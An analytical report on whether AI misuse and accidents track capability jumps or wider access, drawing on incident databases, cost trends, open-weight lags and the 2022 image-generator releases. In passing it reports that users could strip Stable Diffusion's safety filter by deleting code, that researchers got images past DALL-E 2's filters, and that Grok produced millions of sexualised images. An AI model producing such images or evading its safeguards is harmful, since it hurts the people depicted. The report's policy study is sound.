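# Do AI Harms Follow New Capabilities or Wider Access?

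## What is being compared, and how dates can show a cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people through misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a user intends, such as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a family out of its savings. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intends, such as when a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) make the same distinction in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and exclude accidents and incompetent use.

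A sharp rise in either kind of harm may happen because AI systems have become able to do something new, or because something they could already do has become cheap, easy and widely available. Both can be true of the same rise, but they call for different precautions. If harm mostly follows new abilities, the time to check is before a developer releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. If harm mostly follows access, tests on the newest model can miss the problem entirely, because the harm may come from an old model that somebody has just made free. It would then matter more to watch decisions about prices, downloads, app stores and what a social network lets its users post. Each of these can serve as a safety gate, a point at which a system must pass a check or accept restrictions before it goes further, but nobody has enough staff to guard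 every gate equally well.

### Capability, access and harm

A capability jump is the first time any AI system can do a given harmful or risky task well enough to matter. An access jump is a sudden rise in the number of people who can use an existing capability. A wave of harm is a sustained, measurable rise in one kind of damage, so a single severe case or a month of headlines does not count.

Deciding when a capability works "well enough to matter" takes judgement. Software that needs hours of studio recordings and an engineer's help to copy a voice is a different threat from software that needs a few seconds of a video clip. A low threshold dates the capability jump years earlier than a high one, which may put it on the same day as the access jump. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before looking at the harm figures, because otherwise they can choose one that gives the answer they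 want.

Access depends on how a developer releases a model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer can keep the file and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send it requests and receive answers. It can also offer the model through a website or app that anyone can use, often for free. In both cases the developer still holds the file and can raise the price, ban a user or shut the model off. If the developer publishes the file instead, the model has open weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. One common alteration is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small data set to change what it produces.

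Publishing a model's weights can also make safeguards less effective. A safeguard is a measure that makes a model or product refuse, filter or trace harmful use. Anderljung and Hazell list removing sexual or violent pictures from the training data, screening requests and outputs, checking who the customer is, and marking outputs so that investigators can trace them. Most of these work only while users have to go through the developer to use the model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

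A capability often appears first in one expensive frontier model and only later in cheap or open ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use that time to prepare if they notice it has started.

### Five parts of access

"Access" covers at least five things, and they can move separately.

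Price is the easiest to measure. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for about 750 words from its GPT-3.5 Turbo model. A million fraudulent emails of that length would have cost $2,000 to generate.

Skill is harder to define. In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes how computers separated skill from ability. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, an ability that rested on years of expertise. Later, "script kiddies" who understood little ran attack tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, although the attacks themselves were not new. Schneier adds that long professional training tends to instil a moral code as well as knowledge, so people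 who gain ability without skill may be less restrained.

The two explanations also overlap on skill. A model that can carry out a vague instruction from start to finish is more capable than one that needs an expert to guide it, so more people can use it. Under the definitions above, this counts as an access jump if an expert could already do the task with an older system, and as a capability jump if nobody could do it with any earlier system. The rule is a little artificial, and it fits hacking least well, but without a rule like it, every improvement in a model would count as evidence for both explanations.

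Hardware matters because cloud companies can check their customers before letting them use a model that runs only in a data centre. When a model fits on a home computer, people can run it without that check, even if its abilities are modest.

Restrictions are the filters, identity checks and terms of use that a company applies to a model. A company can loosen them overnight, suddenly widening access without any technical change. Finally, distribution is where people find the tool and where its outputs go. People have to find and install a program from an obscure website, but users of a social network already see a button built into it and can share the resulting picture with one tap.

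### Reading a cause from three dates

For any one kind of harm, the method starts with three dates: the first convincing demonstration of the capability, the first wide access to it, and the start of the rise in harm. In an invented example, researchers show in 2018 that software can do some harmful thing, a free app offers it to everyone in 2022, and complaints to the police, flat until then, begin to climb that summer. The four years without a rise are good evidence that the capability alone was not enough to cause one. The capability still mattered, because the app depended on the 2018 work, but the dates identify wider access as the change that set off the rise.

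One sequence could be a coincidence, so the method uses paired comparisons. Each compares the harm that followed two events, one that changed mainly capability and one that changed mainly access. Ideally, both events involve the same task. For example, one company demonstrates a new ability but keeps the model in the laboratory, changing only capability. A year later, another company publishes the weights of a model that is no better, changing only access. If harm stays flat after the demonstration and rises after the publication, access looks like the trigger. If harm rises after the demonstration, perhaps because a few well-equipped criminals copied the technique, capability looks like the trigger.

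Cases in which someone later restricted access are even more useful. When a company starts charging, restores a filter or closes a service, the knowledge of how to do the same things remains, so a fall in harm at that point is hard to explain by capability.

Harm may trail the change that caused it by months or years. Many misuses need more than a model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that after a poison is designed, somebody must still obtain the ingredients and make it. Criminals also take time to learn. Six months without harm after a release is therefore weak evidence that the release will cause none.

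The most common obstacle is that capability and access increase at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) plots faults in Microsoft's AI services over four years. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, which the study dates to March 2022, generative AI accounted for 3% of the incidents in the cloud service. After GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, incident volume rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period. The study attributes the rise to millions of new users. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was also more capable, and the curve cannot separate the two effects. In addition, the incidents were outages and errors, few of which would count as harm to a person.

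### What an incident count contains

The third date, the start of the rise in harm, depends on somebody having counted. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three things that an uncorrected count of incidents mixes up. Put as a product, they are:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

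An access jump raises the first factor, and a capability jump raises the second, often from zero. More press interest or a more active editor raises the third, which increases the total even if the amount of harm hasn't changed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) breaks the last factor into six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by a database and judged within its scope. The losses multiply, so if half of all cases pass each filter, one in 64 gets through. If a new law or a scandal then raises the share passing one filter from half to nearly all, the count nearly doubles.

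Two public databases supply most of the figures that journalists and researchers quote. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms, mainly from press reports. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on its front page was 1828. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, scans the news automatically. It listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026.

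Much of that tenfold gap comes from differences in definition and method. The OECD counts both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries for the first days of December 2026 include Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI might end humanity, and the Greek prime minister talking to students about faked videos. Each entry adds one to the total, even *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, which covers around 3 million pictures that a chatbot on the social network X produced in under two weeks.

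Search effort distorts the AI Incident Database more directly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026, and Atherton reported 148 for May to July, 37% more. But the later batch includes a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by noticing some manipulated election videos there and then working backwards through the local press. It also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, and the warning applies equally to the quarterly totals.

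A new category or counting rule can make recorded harms jump on a particular day. Until November 2024 the OECD sorted articles with older machine-learning methods. It then switched to large language models, and according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* it is still relabelling the earlier records. The monitor also gathers articles on an event for only four days, so a story that runs for months will probably appear as several incidents. Other sources have similar problems, because the FBI's category for AI-related complaints is new and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse imagery, can count only what its analysts find.

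Press attention matters most, because both databases depend on it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media and reflects how people report incidents more than what occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Some kinds of harm also make the news more easily than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and found that the numbers were low and flat until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020, and rose faster after 2022. Fake sexual images and grooming feature heavily in the recent years. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event for a newspaper to report.

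One crude correction is to divide the number of reported incidents by the volume of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, found that reported incidents were rising while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. That share has now fallen, according to the monitor's front page. Reported incidents have therefore grown no faster than AI news overall. This weakens the more alarming interpretations of the raw counts, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the share would also stay flat if use, harm and public interest all grew together.

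### How much skill misuse took in 2023 and early 2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the methods people used in such reports, but it is now dated. It covers media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers used a commercial-style listening tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, then searched by hand with a list of keywords. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report independently, noted the tactics involved and settled their disagreements by discussion.

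Nearly nine in ten cases exploited what the tools could do, such as imitating a face or voice, rather than attacking the AI system itself. Impersonation was the most common tactic. The aim was to influence public opinion in 27% of cases, to make money from products or services in 21%, and to commit fraud in 18%. Attacks on the models were mostly demonstrations by researchers, and the team found only two in real use. The team concluded that most misuse relied on easily accessible capabilities and took minimal technical expertise. They also observed that impersonation scams, forgery and fake personas all existed long before generative AI, which made them cheaper and more potent.

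The nine-in-ten figure measures whether somebody used a tool or attacked one, not how much skill they needed, for which Marchal and colleagues gave no percentage. Their conclusion about skill still favours access, since it describes ordinary people doing familiar things with ready-made products. But the sample starts in January 2023, when such products were already public, so it can't be compared with a period before their release. Some of the potency they describe also came from more realistic output, which is a matter of capability. And the press finds clumsy fakes of politicians more easily than it finds a competent intruder who used AI to disguise malicious code. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert misuse is probably under-represented, and that the visible misuse may well be the kind that takes the least skill.

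### Counts set against use

Yearly incident totals are often reported without any measure of use. Booth (2026), writing for TIME, cited AI Incident Database figures showing that reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. It may be, but 362 incidents among a billion users would be a lower rate than 149 among a hundred million.

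Self-driving cars show how much the missing denominator matters, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared those mandatory reports with the press-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none). The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state had at least one collision on file in every month. Press-based counts therefore missed most collisions, even in a field with few companies that reporters are eager to cover. The number of press-reported incidents was flat over the period, but the number per mile driven declined. That decline was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the cars were becoming more dangerous per mile.

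AI in general has no measure of use equivalent to the mile. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build one from public figures for 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averages four series: generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on API access, which they count twice. Each series is set to 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about a fifth of the starting level.

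The researchers then recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. If newer models did more harm per use, the ratio should have risen. On this evidence, the growth in recorded incidents between 2023 and 2025 came more from wider use than from more dangerous models.

The evidence is thin, as Trout and colleagues admit. Three yearly points are too few to establish a trend, several series have no figure for 2023, and the incident index combines harm done, harm prevented and harm alleged in court. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in AI looking insurable. The study's closest like-for-like comparison is much less dramatic than the headline ratio. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. That is roughly what one would expect if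 misuse scales with use, although the moderation figure also depends on how hard OpenAI looks for misuse.

Averages of this kind can fall without anyone becoming safer, because most use of AI is harmless and new users asking for recipes lower the ratio. For a specific misuse, the denominator should be the number of people who have the tool used for it. A falling average also doesn't rule out worse extreme cases. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents have become more severe, from a chatbot's false refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

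Abraham and colleagues came closer to a test for one kind of harm, deepfakes (fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people). They took 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for the number of people with the tools, and Google searches to adjust for public attention. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series jumps earlier, in March 2022, and stays high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both programs seem to date from 2023. If so, something else caused the jump, and the method can't identify a cause without correct release dates.

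The same data include a rare case in which access was cut back. After the video platform TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, the adjusted deepfake signal fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a large and statistically significant drop. International declarations and laws between 2022 and 2024 produced no such drop. Abraham and colleagues infer that measures work when they apply at a point the material has to pass through. This would support the access explanation, but the raw count was close to zero around the time of TikTok's change, so the finding rests on very few incidents.

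All these studies start with harms that people had already noticed, and that choice can by itself bias the answer. People cannot misuse a tool they do not have, so every wave of misuse follows some jump in access. Someone who studies only these waves will therefore conclude that access caused them. The comparison also needs capabilities that reached millions of people without a rise in harm, and frightening demonstrations that were not followed by harm.

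## How capability and access combine to produce harm

A short formula helps to show when capability should matter more, when access should, and why the two are hard to separate afterwards. It splits one kind of harm over a fixed period, say a month, into five factors:

harm = N × a × s × d × u

N is the number of people who can reach the tool, a is the share of them who attempt the harm that month, and s is the chance that an attempt works. d is the average damage from a success, and u is the share of otherwise successful attempts that no filter, bank, platform or police force blocks. The formula is only an illustration, and all the numbers used in it below are invented.

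Greater capability mainly raises the success rate (s) and the damage each success can do (d). Wider access mainly raises the number of people who can use the tool (N). Convenience also raises the share of them who try (a), since more people will try something that takes one tap. Publishing a model's weights raises N, and it also raises the share of attempts that safeguards don't stop (u), because the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers no longer apply.

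*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar path in words. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The initial harm is the theft of sensitive files. The impact depends on what the files contain and who buys them, and could include deaths if a foreign state uses them to copy a weapon. The same capability can therefore have very different values of d.

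### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people have access to a tool for some kind of fraud and 1% of them try it in a given month, which makes 100 attempts. The tool is poor, so only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, and banks block half of those. Each successful fraud costs the victim $5,000. The expected harm is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $25 a month.

The tool can improve until one attempt in ten works, and the number of people with access to it can grow to a million.

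| Chance that an attempt works | 10,000 people have access | 1,000,000 people have access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 a month | $2,500 a month |
| 1 in 10 | $25,000 a month | $2,500,000 a month |

While the tool hardly ever works, giving it to a hundred times as many people adds less than $2,500 a month in losses, too little to show up in fraud statistics. Once it works, losses grow with the number of users, and the same hundredfold increase adds almost $2.5 million a month.

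Whichever of the two changes comes last appears to cause most of the harm, although preventing either one would have avoided at least 99% of it. If the tool improves first and spreads later, the improvement adds about $25,000 a month and the spread adds the other 99% of the rise. If the order is reversed, the improvement appears to account for nearly all of the rise. Access often comes last, because nobody can distribute a tool that doesn't exist yet. But when a company upgrades the model behind an app that hundreds of millions of people already use, the new capability comes last and reaches all of them at once.

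A tool's chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so one that works one time in ten can become at most ten times more reliable. The number of users can still grow a thousandfold, and damage per success has no comparable ceiling. Fake photographs are already close to the limit on reliability. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, and guessing would give about 50%. The share of fakes that people missed therefore rose from 29% to 46%, or about 1.6-fold. If a misuse only requires fooling a viewer, better image quality can do little more to increase the harm, and any large further rise must come from the other factors.

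The example also assumes that newcomers are as likely to attempt fraud as the first 10,000 people were. That is doubtful, because people who seek out an obscure tool tend to have a use for it. If only 0.1% of the additional 990,000 people try, attempts rise from 100 to 1,090, about elevenfold instead of a hundredfold. Convenience could instead raise the rate. If a one-tap version leads 5% of the million to try, there are 50,000 attempts, 500 times the original number. Counts of downloads or accounts can therefore overstate or understate the increase in harm.

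Small differences in blocking rates matter more than they seem to. A filter that stops 90% of attempts allows ten times as much harm as one that stops 99%, because it lets through ten attempts in a hundred instead of one.

### When one success is a catastrophe

Adding up average losses makes sense for fraud, where each case is small and there are many of them. For an engineered epidemic, the more useful quantity is the chance that anybody succeeds at all. If each of n actors has an independent chance q of succeeding, each fails with probability 1 − q, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

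1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe, q, is 1 in 100,000. With 100 actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1%. With 10,000 it is about 9.5%, and with 100,000 it is about 63%, even though each actor is almost certain to fail.

Greater capability can have the same effect without any new actors. If a better model raises q from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, 100 actors bring the chance to 63%. As long as q is small, the chance depends roughly on the product of q and n, so a thousandfold increase in q is as dangerous as a thousandfold increase in the number of actors. In the fraud case, by contrast, a capability confined to 100 people does limited damage.

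Comparing dates also helps little with this kind of harm. Even with 100,000 actors, there is a 37% chance that nothing happens, and the record would then look the same as if the danger had never existed. The formula is probably too pessimistic for a given q, because it assumes that actors succeed or fail independently. If one missing ingredient stops all of them, adding more actors changes little.

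### The access effect and the performance effect

So far capability and access have moved separately, as if they had separate causes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that one underlying trend drives both. They start from a simple relation:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power (compute) to train a model, and p is the model's performance on a direct measure such as its error rate. The function f has two stages. Money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and those operations produce performance at a rate that depends on the training methods. Chips and methods both improve over time, so f gives a higher p for the same i.

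The rise reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given investment buys, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues' main historical example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In 2017, training a program to classify the pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Two trends they report roughly account for this fall. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed about every nine months. Over four years, those rates together would cut the cost 160-fold, compared with the actual fall of more than 200-fold.

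Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer: a large investor that trains frontier models, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each spends a constant amount. "Capability X" appears once performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after the first round of efficiency gains, the company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X and may have found a new capability.

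The large investor's success counts as the capability jump, and the later arrivals make up the growth in access. The same progress in chips and methods produces first the jump and then the wider access, so a delay between a demonstration and a wave of harm is normal. The length of the delay depends on how fast f rises and how widely budgets differ.

A large investor's lead over small developers shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now brings almost no improvement, and small developers have caught up. Harmful tasks can have ceilings too. Once a cloned voice is indistinguishable from the real one, the best laboratory has no advantage over a hobbyist with an adequate program, and testing frontier models provides little information about that harm.

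Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions and discuss how each fails. One is that budgets stay constant, but they have grown. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which widened the gap between the leaders and everybody else. Another assumption is that all developers share the same methods, but the leading companies have largely stopped publishing theirs.

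The third assumption, that people can use only models they train themselves, is the one whose failure matters most for access. Almost everyone who misuses AI uses a model someone else trained, through a product, an API or published weights. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, for example, individuals could get in a day what a large company had paid to build, without the long wait in the three-actor example. Access therefore tends to grow in jumps, when someone decides to make a model available, even though the underlying costs fall smoothly.

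### How fast prices fall

For most users, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year, or 47% per quarter. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year, $6 in two years and less than 50 cents in three.

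Roodman and Bye, of Epoch AI, took five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at successive dates. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 per question. According to the full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, the measurements start in 2023, though coarser evidence suggests that prices had been falling at a similar rate since late 2021.

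The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold per year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If harmful abilities follow the same pattern, most of the price drop comes early, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

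*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Long real-world jobs also involve failed attempts, checking and human time, which may not be getting cheaper nearly as fast.

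A lower price brings in new users only if the old price kept them out. If the price of a task falls from $1,000 to $6, many people can afford it for the first time. A drop from a cent to a tenth of a cent matters to few people except those who want to do the task millions of times. Fraudulent emails were already so cheap to generate in 2023 that later price cuts can explain little of any growth in AI-written fraud by small operators. Price matters more for tasks that keep a model working for hours.

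### How far open models trail closed ones

Prices fall gradually, but publishing a model's weights changes access in a day. The size of the change depends on how good the published model is compared with the closed ones that companies sell. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares major open-weight models with closed ones on a common index, measuring each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the flagship releases that Raschka lists since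 2024 trailed by two to six months at launch.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags, and the gap is not shrinking steadily towards zero. Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026, up from around three months in its October 2025 estimate. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

The lag between open and closed models is longer for hacking skills than Raschka's general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, compares the leading open model on hacking tasks with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of 4 to 7 months that summer, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

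Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. AISI judged the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro to be 5 months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and at least 7 months behind on a long simulated attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model about 8 months behind on a broader set of tests. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make some open models look closer to the frontier than they are. A range of 3 to 8 months covers nearly all of these results.

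The figures measure how long open models took to match an earlier frontier, so they don't establish when today's best closed models will have an open equivalent. An unusually large advance could take longer to copy, as AISI notes about Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. A capability that first appears in an unreleased model may take longer to become open than the public record suggests, but outsiders may not know that the capability already exists.

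Releasing a model's weights changes several parts of access at once. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. In the harm formula, N and u both rise on the day of release, while s stays at a level that paying customers of a closed model had several months earlier.

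Hardware is the last barrier, since the largest open models need expensive machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined the scores of more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fairly modest average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing power AI would need to carry out several past kinds of fraud, disinformation and sexual extortion, and found that nearly all would fit on consumer hardware. Puri acknowledges that models that small may not be good enough to carry out every such campaign.

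These measurements suggest that a general-purpose model's new ability reaches open-weight models in a few months and home computers in about a year. Toner's adaptation buffer lasts roughly that long by default.

### Where the formula fails

When one of the formula's five factors changes, people respond in ways that change the others. The formula does not account for these responses because it treats the factors as independent.

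The chance that a harmful attempt succeeds can rise after a model's release as people find better ways to instruct it, connect it to other software and share what works, so harm can grow for months with no new model and no new users. AISI says its tests probably understate slightly what open models can do, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of them. Determined users also switch to other tools when they are blocked. Puri expects bans by companies such as OpenAI to make small models that run offline more attractive. If so, a filter on one product reduces total harm by less than its own statistics indicate.

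Defenders also learn, and Bernardi and colleagues sort their responses into three kinds, which correspond fairly well to factors in the formula. Avoidance makes people less likely to try, for example by credibly threatening punishment. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as when a company trains its staff to recognise phishing. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for instance with backup systems and rapid repairs. They point to road deaths among British pedestrians, which rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, although cars did not become less common or less powerful.

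Because such responses take time, the speed of an increase in access matters as well as its size, but the formula has no term for speed. A million new users over ten years may do less harm than the same million in a week. The outcome also depends on whether better AI helps defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. An old hacking tool would then become less effective even as more people obtained it. They doubt that this works everywhere. For example, a very capable model of proteins may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

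Capability and access are hard to compare mainly because a better product attracts more users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from legitimate work. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 to enormous publicity, but according to the paper, nobody used it for economically valuable work. Heavy use of open models began in the summer of 2026, with models that could do many of the programming tasks companies had been paying Anthropic for. Anyone could have downloaded R1, so the number of people with access, N, was already large, and the improvement in capability raised the share of them who used open models.

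Misuse can follow the same pattern, in which case a surge in users doesn't prove that wider access caused the misuse. The same caution applies to Trout and colleagues' finding that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, since some of the growth in use came from people who started using AI because the models had improved.

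## Image and video generators with public weights

In 2022, two companies released image generators of similar quality four months apart. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, behind a waiting list and filters, while Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The two releases are among the closest things to a paired comparison in the history of AI misuse, because DALL-E 2 brought a new ability to turn a sentence into a realistic picture, and Stable Diffusion let anyone use a similar ability in private.

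Both programs are diffusion models. During training, a developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it step by step. The model can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written description. People had long been able to fake photographs with editing software, and from about 2017 with early AI programs, but the work took skill and the results often looked wrong.

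### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company removed sexual pictures from the training data, blocked requests for explicit content and for named celebrities, screened the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent.

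Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August. Axios judged at the time that it offered "a similar level of image-making prowess" with far fewer restrictions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put the cost of training it at about $600,000, but the weights took up only 4.2 gigabytes and ran on fairly cheap home hardware. Stability AI's licence forbade abuse, but the company could not enforce it on other people's computers, and users could simply remove the safety filter.

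Reports of abuse came within a month. That September, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the US national security adviser and the White House science office about the "unsafe release". In her letter, archived by Vote Smart, she cited generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms, as well as threads on the message board 4chan devoted to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She thought users had probably made sexual images of children too, and she asked the officials to consider export controls on such models. She conceded that nobody could know how much illegal use there was, because it happened on private machines.

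The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied in October with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), which described Stable Diffusion as similar to proprietary competitors such as DALL-E 2. That similarity helps Eshoo's argument more than it hurts it, because if the two models could do much the same things, a difference in ability cannot explain why the complaints were about only one of them.

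Longer-term figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, that online threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 surge in Abraham and colleagues' raw deepfake count fits that timing. No official series shows when the rise began, because the IWF started monitoring AI-generated abuse material in early 2023 and its American counterpart started counting AI-related reports that January, so neither has a baseline from before Stable Diffusion.

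A more serious flaw in the comparison is that OpenAI had filtered its training data, while Stability AI used web pictures that included a lot of pornography and some child abuse material. A model trained on few sexual images is worse at producing them, whoever uses it. The two systems were therefore similar at making pictures in general but not at making harmful sexual ones, and Stable Diffusion may have been the first text-to-image model that could do the latter well. If so, its release in August 2022 was a jump in capability as well as access.

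Popularity may also explain part of the difference. In its *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Stability AI said that its image models underpinned up to 80% of all AI-generated imagery. The company had a reason to overstate its share, but if the figure is roughly right, most abusive images would come from Stable Diffusion even if its users were no more likely than others to make them. Popularity would not explain why almost none came from DALL-E 2.

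The waiting list is also a poor explanation for the lack of evidence that DALL-E 2 was abused at scale. OpenAI dropped the list later in 2022 but kept the filters, and three years on Kamachee and colleagues still had no such evidence. The filters, the cleaned training data and OpenAI's power to ban users probably did more to prevent abuse than the small number of early users did. That power only helps if a company uses it. Grok, for example, is also a closed service, but it later generated millions of sexualised pictures.

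### Cheap fine-tuning

Early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces were common in the training data. From September 2022, new techniques let users teach the model what a particular person looked like from a few photographs, so anyone with pictures online could become a target.

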